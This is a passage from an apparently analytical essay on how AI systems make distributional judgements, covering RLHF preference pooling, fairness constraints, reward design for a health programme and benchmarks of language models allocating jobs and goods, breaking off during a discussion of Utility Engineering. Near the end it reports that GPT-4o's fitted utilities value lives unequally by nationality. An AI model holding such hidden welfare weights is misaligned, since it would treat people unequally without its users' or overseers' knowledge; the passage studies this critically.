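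*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader case against maximising combined preferences. In one example, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Adding up their answers would favour copying, but the users reported only their own enjoyment. The paper suggests that copyright holders might have a veto. For judgements about harmful content, it suggests asking the people most affected, or even giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. It also argues that a single system could not feasibly compute what would best satisfy all of humanity, and that no developer able to build such a system would have the incentive to make it impartial.

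Their alternative is contractualist: a rule gets its authority from fair agreement among the people it affects. Developers would align each system with norms that people had negotiated for its role, much as a self-driving car follows the rules of the road. On one account of fairness, the norms must leave everyone better off than at a fair starting point. On another, from Rawls and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, the norms must be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

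Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that if people do not agree, a system can follow norms that they would accept under suitable conditions. Where a system barely affects outsiders, each party can run its own. They also expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a scale for ranking every outcome. That is plausible for a norm such as "do not deceive users", but less so for the two pupils, who want the same hours. Both would be better off with any split that gives each of them some hours than with no tutoring, but B could object to 20 hours and A to 50. Deciding whose objection is reasonable requires comparing A's loss with B's.

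Later work supports their account of the problem more than their proposed solution. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers and finds that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. In 2026, the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich (IEAI) repeated the claim that most widely deployed systems rely on this assumption.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, try to make contractualism practical. They treat the ideal agreement as the one that maximises the Nash product of people's gains over what they would get without cooperating. Since finding it may be slow or expensive, a system chooses a cheaper method, such as following a rule or simulating a negotiation, by maximising the expected value of

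(Δu1 × Δu2 × ... × ΔuN) − C,

where each Δu is one person's gain and C is the cost of the method. Another of their shortcuts uses stored "welfare trade-off ratios", which are welfare weights under a different name. They suggest equal weights as a reasonable default.

Subtracting the cost C also removes the main attraction of the Nash product, which is that its ranking of options doesn't depend on the units used for each person's utility. Suppose a rule yields a product of 12 with C = 1, and a simulated negotiation yields 14 with C = 4. The rule ranks higher, with a score of 11 against 10. If an analyst records one person's utility in units half the size, both products double, and the negotiation ranks higher, with 24 against 23.

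Levine and colleagues tested the idea by prompting language models with 240 cases, such as whether an AI agent should open a protected file when its owner, a research collaborator, can't be reached. Models that simulated a negotiation gave nearly all the answers the researchers had marked as correct, while models told to follow rules did badly on the hard cases. In those cases, however, breaking the rule benefited everyone, including the person it was meant to protect. A model applying only the Pareto principle would also break the rule, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a model should divide gains when people's interests conflict.

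### Waiting, tossing a coin or offering a menu

If a system declines to rank the remaining options, something else determines who gets what. The strictest rule, which Pivato attributes to Robbins, allows economists to recommend only Pareto improvements on the status quo and treats everything else as a political question. Under that rule, a timetable that gives A 99 of the 100 hours never changes.

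Partial comparisons reduce the influence of the status quo but do not remove it. Suppose the system may change last year's timetable only if the new split is better for every weight between 1 and 2. If A had 90 hours last year, the system can give A between about 68 and 80, but if A had 30, it can give A between 50 and 70. The pupil who started with more can keep an advantage that nobody has defended. If there is no timetable yet, waiting for agreement gives both pupils nothing, which is worse for both than any split that gives each some hours.

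Tossing a coin can leave both pupils worse off in expectation, even if it seems fairer. If the toss decides whether A gets 50 or 80 hours, expected utility is 16.0 for A and 5.8 for B. Giving A 65 hours yields 16.1 for A and 5.9 for B. The odds also depend on which options the designer lists, since adding 75 and 78 hours would favour A.

With a menu such as Kim and colleagues' portfolio, a person makes the decision. If the menu offers 50, 65 and 80 hours, A's family will choose 80 and B's family will choose 50. A head teacher choosing for both pupils would have to decide how much B's utility should count, but she could at least see from the menu that 30 hours depend on that decision, which she could not see if the system recommended only 80.

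## How do designers of AI systems make the judgement, openly or by default?

Designers of AI systems make a distributional judgement when they pick a score to optimise, even if they never discuss it, because the score determines how much each person's gain counts. They often pick a score because it is standard or easy to compute. A head teacher who picks a timetable from a menu can see how much depends on her choice, but most AI systems don't offer anyone such a menu.

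### The welfare weights of a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who won't. Developers usually train one by minimising its average error on past cases, which counts every mistake equally. Suppose a lender has records of 900 applicants from one group and 100 from another. One model gets 5 per cent of the larger group and 30 per cent of the smaller group wrong, making 75 errors. A second model gets 9 per cent of each group wrong, making 90. A lender that minimises average error would choose the first model. It would choose the second only if it counted an error in the smaller group more than about 1.7 times as heavily as one in the larger.

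Rosenfeld and Xu describe accuracy as a scarce resource when no available model is right about everyone, because choosing a model then means choosing who gets the correct predictions. A designer could weight each correct prediction by its value to the person concerned, but people would then have a reason to exaggerate that value.

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, work backwards from a classifier's decisions to the welfare weights that would justify them. They imagine a planner who divides a limited good to maximise a weighted sum of utilities. At the best division, the planner cannot raise the sum by moving a little of the good from one person to another. This means that

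w × m

is the same for everyone, where w is a person's welfare weight and m is how much that person would gain from a little more of the good. If a lender's model gives Ann and Bob equal loans, and an extra pound would do Bob four times as much good, the decision is optimal only if Ann's weight is four times Bob's. If the model approves Ann and refuses Bob, and approval would benefit him four times as much, her weight must be at least four times his.

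Hendren used the same kind of inversion to find the weights implicit in American taxes. In both cases the inferred weights depend on what the analyst assumes about utility. If Ann and Bob would benefit equally from an extra pound, their equal loans imply equal weights. The method therefore shows what someone who defends the lender's decisions has to believe about Bob, but it can't prove that the lender undervalues him.

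Designers who notice unequal results often add a fairness constraint, which limits the gap between two groups' rates of approval or error but doesn't specify what either rate should be. Hu and Chen prove that tightening such a limit can leave both groups worse off. Suppose a lender approves 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another. If required to bring the gap below 10 points, it might cut approvals to 38 and 30 per cent. A designer who always prefers the smaller gap would accept this change, although it violates the Pareto principle.

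The lender's data scientists chose the weights in these examples when they chose what to minimise, but an applicant sees only an approval or a refusal. Rosenfeld and Xu want designers to state what such a choice involves: which resource is scarce, who competes for it, what those people want and know, how they can influence the result, how predictions become decisions, and which social welfare function the objective implies. A designer may set some of these aside but should say so. For the school that offers extra help before an exam, the statement would cover how many places there are, whether the selected pupils will turn up, and whether some can make themselves look more suitable than they are.

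### How RLHF combines people's comparisons

Developers of chatbots face the same issue when they use RLHF. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes the three steps this usually takes. Developers first train a language model on good examples of the task. They then have it produce pairs of responses to the same prompts, ask human labellers which response in each pair is better, and fit a reward model to their choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model from the first step.

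Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how labellers choose. The usual one, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that a single score r(y) lies behind everyone's answers, and that a labeller picks response y1 over y2 with probability

e^r(y1) / (e^r(y1) + e^r(y2)).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, and a response whose score is one point higher wins about 73 per cent of the time. The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded answers most likely.

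The developer pools labellers' answers without recording whose they were, so it matters who the labellers are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if they are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the trained model optimises an implicit rule for combining their views, which need not match society's preferences. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the procedure also assumes that each labeller has a preference to report, that the task captures it, and that pooling recovers the truth when labellers disagree. The last assumption makes sense if labellers are trying to spot the same factual error, but less sense if they want different things.

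Suppose 100 people compare outputs A and B. Sixty would each gain 1 unit of utility from getting A instead of B, and the other forty would each lose 3. If everyone picks the output they prefer, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons and gets the higher reward. But total utility is 60 units higher under B, because with A the sixty would gain 60 units in total and the forty would lose 120.

If the forty would instead lose only half a unit each, everyone would still give the same answers, but A would have the higher sum, by 40 units. No method that uses only these answers can select the output with the higher sum in both cases.

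Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove more generally that no algorithm can always recover the ranking of outputs by average utility, even with unlimited comparisons. They also show that if developers sample pairs evenly, a reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons ranks outputs by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an output wins against the others. Borda count is an old voting rule, so developers who pool comparisons this way are using a voting rule, usually without having chosen it as one.

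That system's result depends on which outputs the developer includes. For example, the developer might add C, a slightly worse version of B that everyone ranks just below B.

| Output | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If output A has a higher reward than output B when they are the only two, adding a slightly worse copy of B can give B the highest reward, even though nobody's view of A or B has changed. Adding a slightly worse copy of A would strengthen A instead. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to similar options among the flaws that RLHF inherits from Borda count.

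Another is that people can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the sixty who prefer A claimed to like C better than B, B's average would fall to 40 per cent and A would again come first, with 60 per cent.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the effect on a minority with a chatbot that advises American high school students about college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather see something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but a poorer student could miss the chance to find out how to afford college, and would have no way of knowing that other customers' answers were the reason. The company chose the rule for combining its customers' preferences when it pooled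 their answers.

Pooling still produces a reward that ranks outputs by average utility if people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every output. Giving less weight to extreme preferences can also be an advantage because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note, catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous. They propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each output instead of a single number. A wide range indicates that people may disagree about that output, but the developer still has to decide what to do about it.

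*Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that a prompt may have several acceptable answers, and that even methods designed for diverse users can reduce those answers to one target.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

The examples above assume that people always pick the output they prefer. Real choices are less consistent, and how consistent they are partly reflects how much people care. Someone who barely prefers A may sometimes pick B, while someone with a lot at stake rarely picks the output they like less. Economists and computer scientists describe how reliable choices are with a number β, which multiplies the difference in utility in the Bradley-Terry formula. With β = 1, the sixty people who would gain 1 unit from A pick it 73 per cent of the time, and the forty who would lose 3 pick it 5 per cent of the time. A then wins only 46 per cent of all comparisons, so the pooled reward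 ranks B first, as the sum of utilities does. With β = 2, people choose more reliably, A wins 53 per cent, and the pooled reward ranks A first.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility users can lose when their answers are pooled into one reward. They say the pooled reward represents a "mythical user" whose utility best explains everyone's answers. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the best achievable average utility.

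Some distortion is unavoidable. If each person makes one comparison and utilities lie between 0 and 1, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 1.08 when β = 1 and 2.5 when β = 5. An example similar to the one in their proof shows why. A fifth of users get a utility of 1 from response a and nothing from any other response. The rest get 0.1 from every response except a, which gives them nothing. With β = 5, the minority almost always picks a, while the majority picks it about 38 per cent of the time because they have so little at stake. Overall, a wins almost exactly half its comparisons, and so does every other response. The data look like a series of coin tosses, yet the average utility from a is 0.2 and from any other response 0.08.

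RLHF can do worse than this minimum. If training may change the model freely, its distortion with β = 5 could reach 6.4. But developers normally penalise changes, and Gölz and colleagues show that the worst-case distortion can then grow exponentially with β. The fitted scores are most accurate for the pairs that labellers compare most often. If the penalty prevents the model from producing the outputs in those pairs, the model must choose among outputs whose scores are unreliable. If developers also select the two outputs in a pair together, rather than independently, the distortion may have no upper limit.

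An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback does achieve the minimum. It uses no scores and looks for a mixture of outputs that no other permitted mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons. This protects average utility better in the worst case, but it still doesn't reveal how strongly people prefer one output to another. If sixty people always pick A and forty always pick B, Nash learning also produces A every time, however much the forty lose.

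Gölz and colleagues extend their warning to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users compare responses from two anonymous models and the site fits one set of scores to all the votes. The top-ranked model could be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one. These results describe the worst possible populations of users, so they don't establish how much utility any actual chatbot or leaderboard loses.

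The standard used to judge RLHF itself rests on a distributional judgement. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility a minimal requirement, but an average ignores how unequally utility is distributed. Their model also gives everyone the same β, which puts people's utilities on a common scale. As a result, a labeller who chooses erratically because they are tired appears to have little at stake. Some such assumption is necessary before anyone can talk about averages, so researchers who criticise RLHF for a hidden aggregation rule are measuring it against another rule that somebody has to justify.

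### Separate rewards and stated limits

Chakraborty and colleagues replace the pooled reward with a separate one for each group. They first show that pooling weights each group's preferences by its share of the labels. In one experiment, they trained a single reward model on the preferences of two groups that wanted different kinds of response, and varied the ratio of one group to the other.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
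|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

At every ratio except the first, the pooled model predicted minority members' choices correctly less than half the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

MaxMin-RLHF sorts labellers into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward model to each group, and then repeatedly trains the language model to improve the score of whichever group is lowest. In a test on a small language model, the trained model beat the original in 60 per cent of comparisons judged by the minority's standards, against 45 per cent for a model trained with a pooled reward in which the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1. It also did slightly better by the majority's standards, at 57.5 per cent against 55. The language model GPT-4 stood in for the human labellers and judges, so the test shows that the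 method can work when groups are clearly distinct, but provides less evidence about real people.

MaxMin-RLHF states its social welfare function openly and cites Sen's account of the egalitarian rule. But comparisons cannot establish which group is worst off. They reveal only differences between outputs, so a developer can add any constant to a group's scores without contradicting its answers. Suppose the sixty people get 1 from A and 0 from B, and the forty get −3 from A and 0 from B. The lowest utility is −3 under A and 0 under B, so maximin selects B. Adding 5 to both of the forty's scores gives them 2 from A and 5 from B, which fits the same choices. The lowest utility is then 1 under A and 0 under B, so maximin selects A.

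The method gives a group of fifty people the same protection as a group of fifty million, so splitting or merging groups can change the result. According to *MPO* (2025), training several reward models also takes substantial resources, and balancing competing objectives can make training unstable.

A chatbot that has information about its users can avoid part of the conflict by giving them different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a single policy that takes account of the user's groups, which can overlap, as with students and people with low incomes. The method gives every group the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole, and it needs only one comparison from each person. Halving a group's share of the population roughly doubles the comparisons needed for the same accuracy, so small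 groups are harder to protect.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, the best fixed mixture of coffees would have given, on average, 8 per cent more utility than their method and 28 per cent more than Nash learning. The developer has to name the groups in advance, and a group that nobody names has no guarantee of its own. Giving each user a personal answer also resolves less when people compete for the same thing, because a chatbot cannot give two users the last appointment at a clinic.

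When everyone has to live with one policy, someone must decide how much weight each person's welfare gets. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, say that RLHF largely sidesteps this question, and offer a way to answer it directly. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an output's features, such as its length or politeness. A policy's effects can then be summarised as a list of numbers, one for each feature, and everyone's welfare is a weighted sum of that list. A planner chooses the welfare weights, adds any limits on harm to individuals or groups, and finds the best policy with standard optimisation software.

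The example with A and B shows the effects of the planner's choices. The next table measures utility relative to a coin toss between the two outputs, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do.

| Rule | Chance of A | Each of the 60 | Each of the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 100% | +0.5 | −1.5 | −30 |
| Follow one person at random | 60% | +0.1 | −0.3 | −6 |
| Highest sum, but nobody loses more than 0.2 | 30% | −0.2 | +0.6 | +12 |
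| Highest sum | 0% | −0.5 | +1.5 | +30 |

Nobody can gain by lying about their preferences if the rule is to follow a person chosen at random, an advantage the table doesn't show. But here that rule yields a lower total than a coin toss. The limit on harm protects the sixty but lowers total utility by 18 units. A planner who sees these figures could reasonably choose any of the last three rules, and would have to tell the people affected why.

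Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify using a weighted sum, but the theorem leaves open both the weights and the scale of each person's utility.

### Writing the function down first

Designers can also start with the social welfare function. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, ask them to begin by listing the task, the people it affects, the goals and the constraints. They then define each person's utility and choose a function that combines them. One way to use the function is to train a model for accuracy alone and let a separate program make the decisions that maximise welfare. Another is to build the function into training, by minimising

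prediction error − λ × social welfare.

The parameter λ is the amount of extra error that the designer would accept for one more unit of welfare.

The running example is a bank that decides on mortgages. In a simple version, an applicant's utility is the size of the loan multiplied by the probability of repaying it. Suppose two people, with 95 and 90 per cent chances of repaying, each ask for £100,000, and the bank can lend only £100,000 in total. The sum of their utilities is highest when the first applicant gets everything. The product of their utilities, known as the Nash product, is highest when each gets £50,000, and the lower of the two utilities is highest when the first applicant gets about £48,600 and the second gets the rest.

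A critic can see what the bank's assumptions leave out because the bank has written them down. This measure of utility ignores how badly each applicant needs a home. Chen and Hooker suggest that a loan could count for more when the applicant is poorer. For simplicity, they also treat the applicants as the only people affected, but they note that the bank, its shareholders and the wider community might be included. The bank makes all these choices, and applicants can challenge them only if the bank publishes them.

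### The AI Economist

The AI Economist is a well-known system with a stated social welfare function. Stephan Zheng and colleagues, most of them at the software company Salesforce, described it in *Science Advances* in 2022. It designs taxes for a simulated economy in which workers of differing skill gather wood and stone, trade them, and earn coins by building houses. Each worker is a program that learns by trial and error to maximise its own utility, which rises with its coins and falls with its labour.

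A second program, the planner, sets a tax rate for each income bracket and divides the revenue equally among the workers. The planner and the workers learn at the same time, each adapting to what the other does. The planner's reward is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is total income, and equality is based on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person in a large group has everything.

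In very simple economies, the planner found the taxes that economic theory recommends. In the richer simulation, it scored higher than a free market, the United States federal tax schedule and a formula derived from the work of the economist Emmanuel Saez. In a version released in 2020, the team reported a 16 per cent improvement over the Saez formula. The planner did better than the alternatives even though some workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes.

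Multiplying equality by output sets an exchange rate between them. Take the plain version of the score,

(1 − Gini) × output.

An output of 600 with a Gini coefficient of 0.5 and an output of 500 with a Gini coefficient of 0.4 both score 300, so lowering the coefficient from 0.5 to 0.4 makes up for losing a sixth of output. The trade-off depends on the starting point, and lowering the coefficient from 0.3 to 0.2 makes up for losing only an eighth.

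The AI Economist multiplies the Gini coefficient by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of workers, so that equality is exactly zero when one worker has everything. This adjustment matters in a small economy. With four workers, lowering the unadjusted coefficient from 0.5 to 0.4 offsets the loss of two-sevenths of output.

With four workers, equality times productivity equals the sum of their incomes after each is multiplied by a welfare weight: 2 for the poorest worker, 4/3 for the next, 2/3 for the next and 0 for the richest. If incomes are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the score is about 6.67. If the richest worker's income rises to 5, the score stays the same because the fall in equality cancels out the rise in total income. Publishing the formula lets others work out its weights, but few people would guess without doing the calculation that a system maximising "equality times productivity" places no value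 on an extra coin for the richest person.

The score also counts income rather than utility, so two workers with equal incomes count the same even if one works twice as long. Zheng and colleagues addressed this by training other planners on a weighted sum of utilities, with larger weights for workers with lower incomes. The researchers chose both functions themselves instead of fitting them to public opinion, and published them. The taxes applied only to simulated workers.

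Later researchers have kept the two levels but changed the participants. In the LLM Economist, which Seth Karten and colleagues described in 2025, language models play the planner and up to 100 workers, whose backgrounds follow United States census statistics. The planner tries to raise the workers' total welfare. In one version the workers vote at regular intervals, which gives them some influence over policy, but the researchers still define what counts as welfare.

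### Rewards for a health programme

A system closer to practical use lets staff choose the function. It is designed for the weekly calls in which ARMMAN's health workers encourage mothers to listen to the organisation's messages. A health worker might want to prioritise low-income mothers and older mothers, but turning that request into a reward function takes time and skill.

In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) have a language model write 20 candidate reward functions as code. For each one, a simulator estimates how well the resulting calls would satisfy each part of the request. The user then chooses the sum, product or minimum of these scores as the social welfare function, and the system selects the candidate with the highest value.

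One candidate might improve results by 30 per cent for low-income mothers and 2 per cent for older mothers, while another might improve them by 14 and 12 per cent. The first has the higher sum of improvements, but the second has the higher product and the higher minimum. In an earlier system, the language model made this choice itself. Verma and colleagues found that it sometimes strongly favoured one group, and sometimes picked a candidate that was worse for both groups than another it had written.

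The researchers tested their system in simulations with 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. They took the mothers' characteristics and listening habits from ARMMAN's records but had to invent much of the data on how calls affect listening. On their measure of benefit to the groups named in a request, the new system scored 13.1 and the earlier one 6.8. Neither did much to prevent unintended changes for other groups. When the researchers added an instruction to avoid such changes, the new system reduced them by about two-thirds and its benefit score rose to 15.4.

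The instruction was necessary because the function combines scores for the parts of a request rather than the mothers' utilities. If a request mentions income and age, a mother who neither has a low income nor is older has no score of her own, so even taking the minimum score protects only the groups that somebody mentioned.

The scores also depend on a choice of units. The simulator measures improvement as a percentage of what each group would have had under the existing policy. If low-income mothers would otherwise listen to 1,000 messages and older mothers to 5,000, a 10 per cent improvement means 100 more messages for low-income mothers and 500 more for older mothers, yet both count equally in the sum.

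The judgement is more open in this system than in RLHF, because staff can see the candidates' scores and the rule that selects among them. But the staff choose the function, and the mothers have no part in the procedure. A mother who stops getting calls would learn why only if ARMMAN told her.

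## What do language models choose when they are left to allocate?

A developer can have a general-purpose language model allocate a scarce good without specifying a social welfare function. The model still has to decide who gets what, and an instruction such as "be fair" leaves most of that decision open. Since 2025, several research groups have tested how models make that decision.

### The Social Welfare Function Leaderboard

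*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models released that year. Each model played the mayor of a small town and assigned jobs to 12 members, one job at a time. The jobs were maths problems and questions that require combining several facts. The member who got the job earned a commission even if the job failed, and the others earned nothing. After a failure, the mayor could give the same job to someone else. The test had 63 cases of 50 jobs each, and each case took about 100 rounds.

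The 12 members were smaller language models, which differed widely in ability and running cost. Shi and colleagues grouped the jobs so that the same members tended to do well throughout a case. A mayor could therefore achieve more by relying on a few members, or spread the work and achieve less. After every round the mayor saw each member's record, the overall return and the Gini coefficient. The score for a case was

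(1 − Gini) × return,

where the Gini coefficient applies to the number of jobs each member got, and return is the number of correct answers relative to the cost of computing them. If k of the 12 members share the jobs equally and the rest get none, 1 − Gini is k/12. A value of 0.5 is therefore as unequal as an even split among six members.

| Allocator | Version | Score | 1 − Gini | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
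| Fairness rule | – | 36.46 | 0.959 | 38.90 |
| Efficiency rule | – | 31.24 | 0.250 | 122.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 30.13 | 0.594 | 53.89 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 28.48 | 0.637 | 47.61 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | May 2025 | 28.06 | 0.446 | 69.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 27.98 | 0.490 | 68.93 |
| Random assignment | – | 27.63 | 0.817 | 33.80 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 22.20 | 0.619 | 34.93 |
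| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 18.66 | 0.444 | 46.79 |
| GPT-5-High | August 2025 | 17.97 | 0.415 | 44.26 |

The fairness rule gives each job to whoever has had the fewest so far and breaks ties by return. The efficiency rule picks from the few members with the best return so far. Both beat all 20 models, and random assignment beat 15 of them. A mixed rule, which picks from the six members with the best return so far, scored only 17.01. Popularity with users predicted the results poorly. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro shared first place on the Arena leaderboard for chatbots but came 13th and 19th here.

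These rankings depend on a social welfare function that Shi and colleagues chose. Like the AI Economist's "equality times productivity", it determines how much output a gain in equality is worth. If they had squared the equality term, random assignment would beat all 20 models, and the efficiency rule would fall from above all of them to below 19 of them, judging by each allocator's average equality and return. If only return counted, Hunyuan-TurboS would be the best model and random assignment would rank below every model.

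The order of averaging affects how the models rank. Multiplying Claude Sonnet 4's average equality by its average return gives 33.8, which would put it first, but its published score of 27.98 puts it fifth. The gap could arise if Shi and colleagues calculated a score for each case and then averaged the scores.

### Does "utilitarian" describe the models?

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a "strong default utilitarian orientation". The results partly support this. Every model distributed jobs less equally than random assignment and got a higher return, but no model's return reached 70, while the efficiency rule achieved 122. The instruction to allocate jobs "fairly and efficiently" may explain part of the shortfall, because following it would mean giving up some return for fairness. It cannot explain the result for GPT-5-High, which had the least equal distribution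 of the 20 models and a lower return than all the others except Grok 4.

The label is also wrong by definition, because the return on computing costs is nobody's utility. The members get commissions from the mayor. Each assignment pays one commission whoever receives it, so the total depends only on the number of assignments. A failed job also pays and can then be assigned again, so a mayor who wanted the highest total would look for members who were likely to fail. If each extra commission adds less to a member's utility than the one before, a utilitarian also has a reason to spread them out. "Output-oriented" would be a better description of what Shi and colleagues found.

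Some of the inequality came from mistaken beliefs about who was productive. At the start, each mayor saw the members' marks on general tests, and Grok 4 kept following them. The number of jobs it gave a member had a correlation of 0.88 with the member's marks but only 0.26 with the member's actual return. For DeepSeek-V3-0324, the figures were 0.56 and 0.76. Anyone who inferred Grok 4's welfare weights from its allocations would therefore mistake its poor estimates of productivity for preferences.

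*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of emergency triage, offers a way to separate a model's beliefs from the weight it gives to each kind of error. It asks a model for the probability that a patient has an emergency and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. Together, the two answers show how the model trades off a missed emergency against an unnecessary visit. If a model estimates a 30 per cent chance of an emergency and still advises the patient to stay at home, it is treating a missed emergency as less than about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as bad as an unnecessary visit. An unnecessary visit takes staff time away from other patients, so that ratio is partly a distributional judgement. The mayor experiment has no equivalent measure of each model's beliefs.

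It also involves no people. The mayor's briefing lists scores on tests designed for language models, and a note under the list describes one as a test of "the model's ability" to follow formatting instructions. The allocators therefore had good reason to think that the members were software, and there is nothing unfair about giving most of the work to the better of two programs. I would not use the leaderboard to predict how these models would treat human job applicants.

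### Short answers, threats and promises

Shi and colleagues also changed the mayor's instructions so that models had to give their reasons in one short sentence. Seven of eight models then distributed jobs less equally. This count excludes a ninth, DeepSeek-V3.1, because the paper gives two incompatible starting values for it. Shi and colleagues interpret the change as a shift towards efficiency when models think less. Their figures support this for only some of the models, since return rose for four of the eight and fell for the other four. Kimi K2's equality fell from 0.64 to 0.51 while its return rose from 48 to 59, but Hunyuan-TurboS's equality fell from 0.45 to 0.26 and its return fell from 69 to 47. OpenAI's o3 also did worse on both measures, although its answers did not get any shorter.

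In another test, the researchers told ten models that they must be fair or risk dismissal. Equality rose by 0.08 on average and return fell by about 6. Promising the mayor a stronger position in exchange for fairness had a similar effect. Claude Sonnet 4 reacted most to the threat: its equality rose from 0.48 to 0.70 and its return fell from 72 to 53. But both prompts contained the words "You must be fair", so the change may be due to that order rather than the threat or the promise. Two gentler appeals, to justice and to the team's shared values, contained no order and raised equality by only 0.02 to 0.03.

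More equality did not always reduce output. When Shi and colleagues promised DeepSeek-V3-0324 a stronger position, the equality of its allocations rose from 0.59 to 0.64 and their return rose from 54 to 57. So its original allocations were not the best available under any social welfare function that values both equality and return.

### Dividing goods as people do

A leaderboard compares models with each other and with simple rules, but a developer may also want to know whether a model divides things as people would. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) the same ten problems that the economists Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had given to people in a 2007 study. Each model answered every problem 100 times.

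In one problem, three people have to share three goods and 5 units of money. The numbers show what each good is worth to each person.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Giving good 1 to person 1, good 2 to person 2, good 3 to person 3 and all the money to person 2 leaves everyone with exactly 45, a total of 135. In the original study, 55 per cent of people proposed this allocation. GPT-4o proposed it in 8 per cent of its answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2 per cent and the other two models never. The highest possible total is 140, which requires giving goods 1 and 3 to person 3 and leaves person 1 with no goods.

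In a problem without money, a third of the people chose the exactly equal division. GPT-4o produced it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did. Across the ten problems, the models more often proposed efficient divisions or envy-free ones, in which nobody would prefer someone else's share.

When Hosseini and Khanna instead offered a menu of four or five divisions and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o chose the exactly equal one more than 60 per cent of the time in each of five problems. In the problem where GPT-4o had proposed the equal division only once in 100 attempts, both it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose that division from the menu more than 80 per cent of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 hardly ever chose the equal division, even from a menu.

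It is hard to tell from this evidence whether GPT-4o values equality. The models' explanations suggest why the results of the two tasks differ. They tended to hand out goods one at a time to whoever valued each most, which often leads to an efficient division but seldom to an equal one. Finding the equal division takes a search, which the models don't have to do when they choose from a menu. Even when Hosseini and Khanna instructed GPT-4o to care about minimising inequality, it found the most equal division only about 17 per cent of the time, which looks more like a lack of skill than a lack of concern.

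Agreement with people is not obviously the right standard either. In all but one of the ten problems, the most equal divisions were inefficient. Hosseini and Khanna designed a further problem in which the equal division gives two people 35 each and discards a good, while another division gives them 45 and 65. Someone who prefers the equal division rejects the Pareto principle. People are also inconsistent. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) points to studies in which people often disagreed and hesitated when deciding which patient should receive a kidney.

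More recent work gives further reason to qualify the "utilitarian" label. *Fair Like Us?* (2026), which asks models to judge divisions as if they were recipients, cites a 2025 study in which models were more utilitarian than people. But in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), all 11 models ranked justice above three other principles of medical ethics, including benefit to the patient. Their answers mostly treated justice as an equal distribution of resources, and seldom favoured giving more to patients with greater need. An equal split can be as bad for a very ill patient as a rule that maximises output, because neither considers how badly off that patient is.

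### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known claim that models have stable welfare weights comes from Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one country or some number in another, and fitted utilities to the choices. For each country they then fitted a curve

U(N) = a × ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives saved. To find how many American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life, set the two curves equal. The answer is

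N = e^((bJ − bA) / aA),

where J stands for Japan and A for the United States. For GPT-4o, N was roughly 10. The model also ranked lives in the United States below lives in China, and those below lives in Pakistan.

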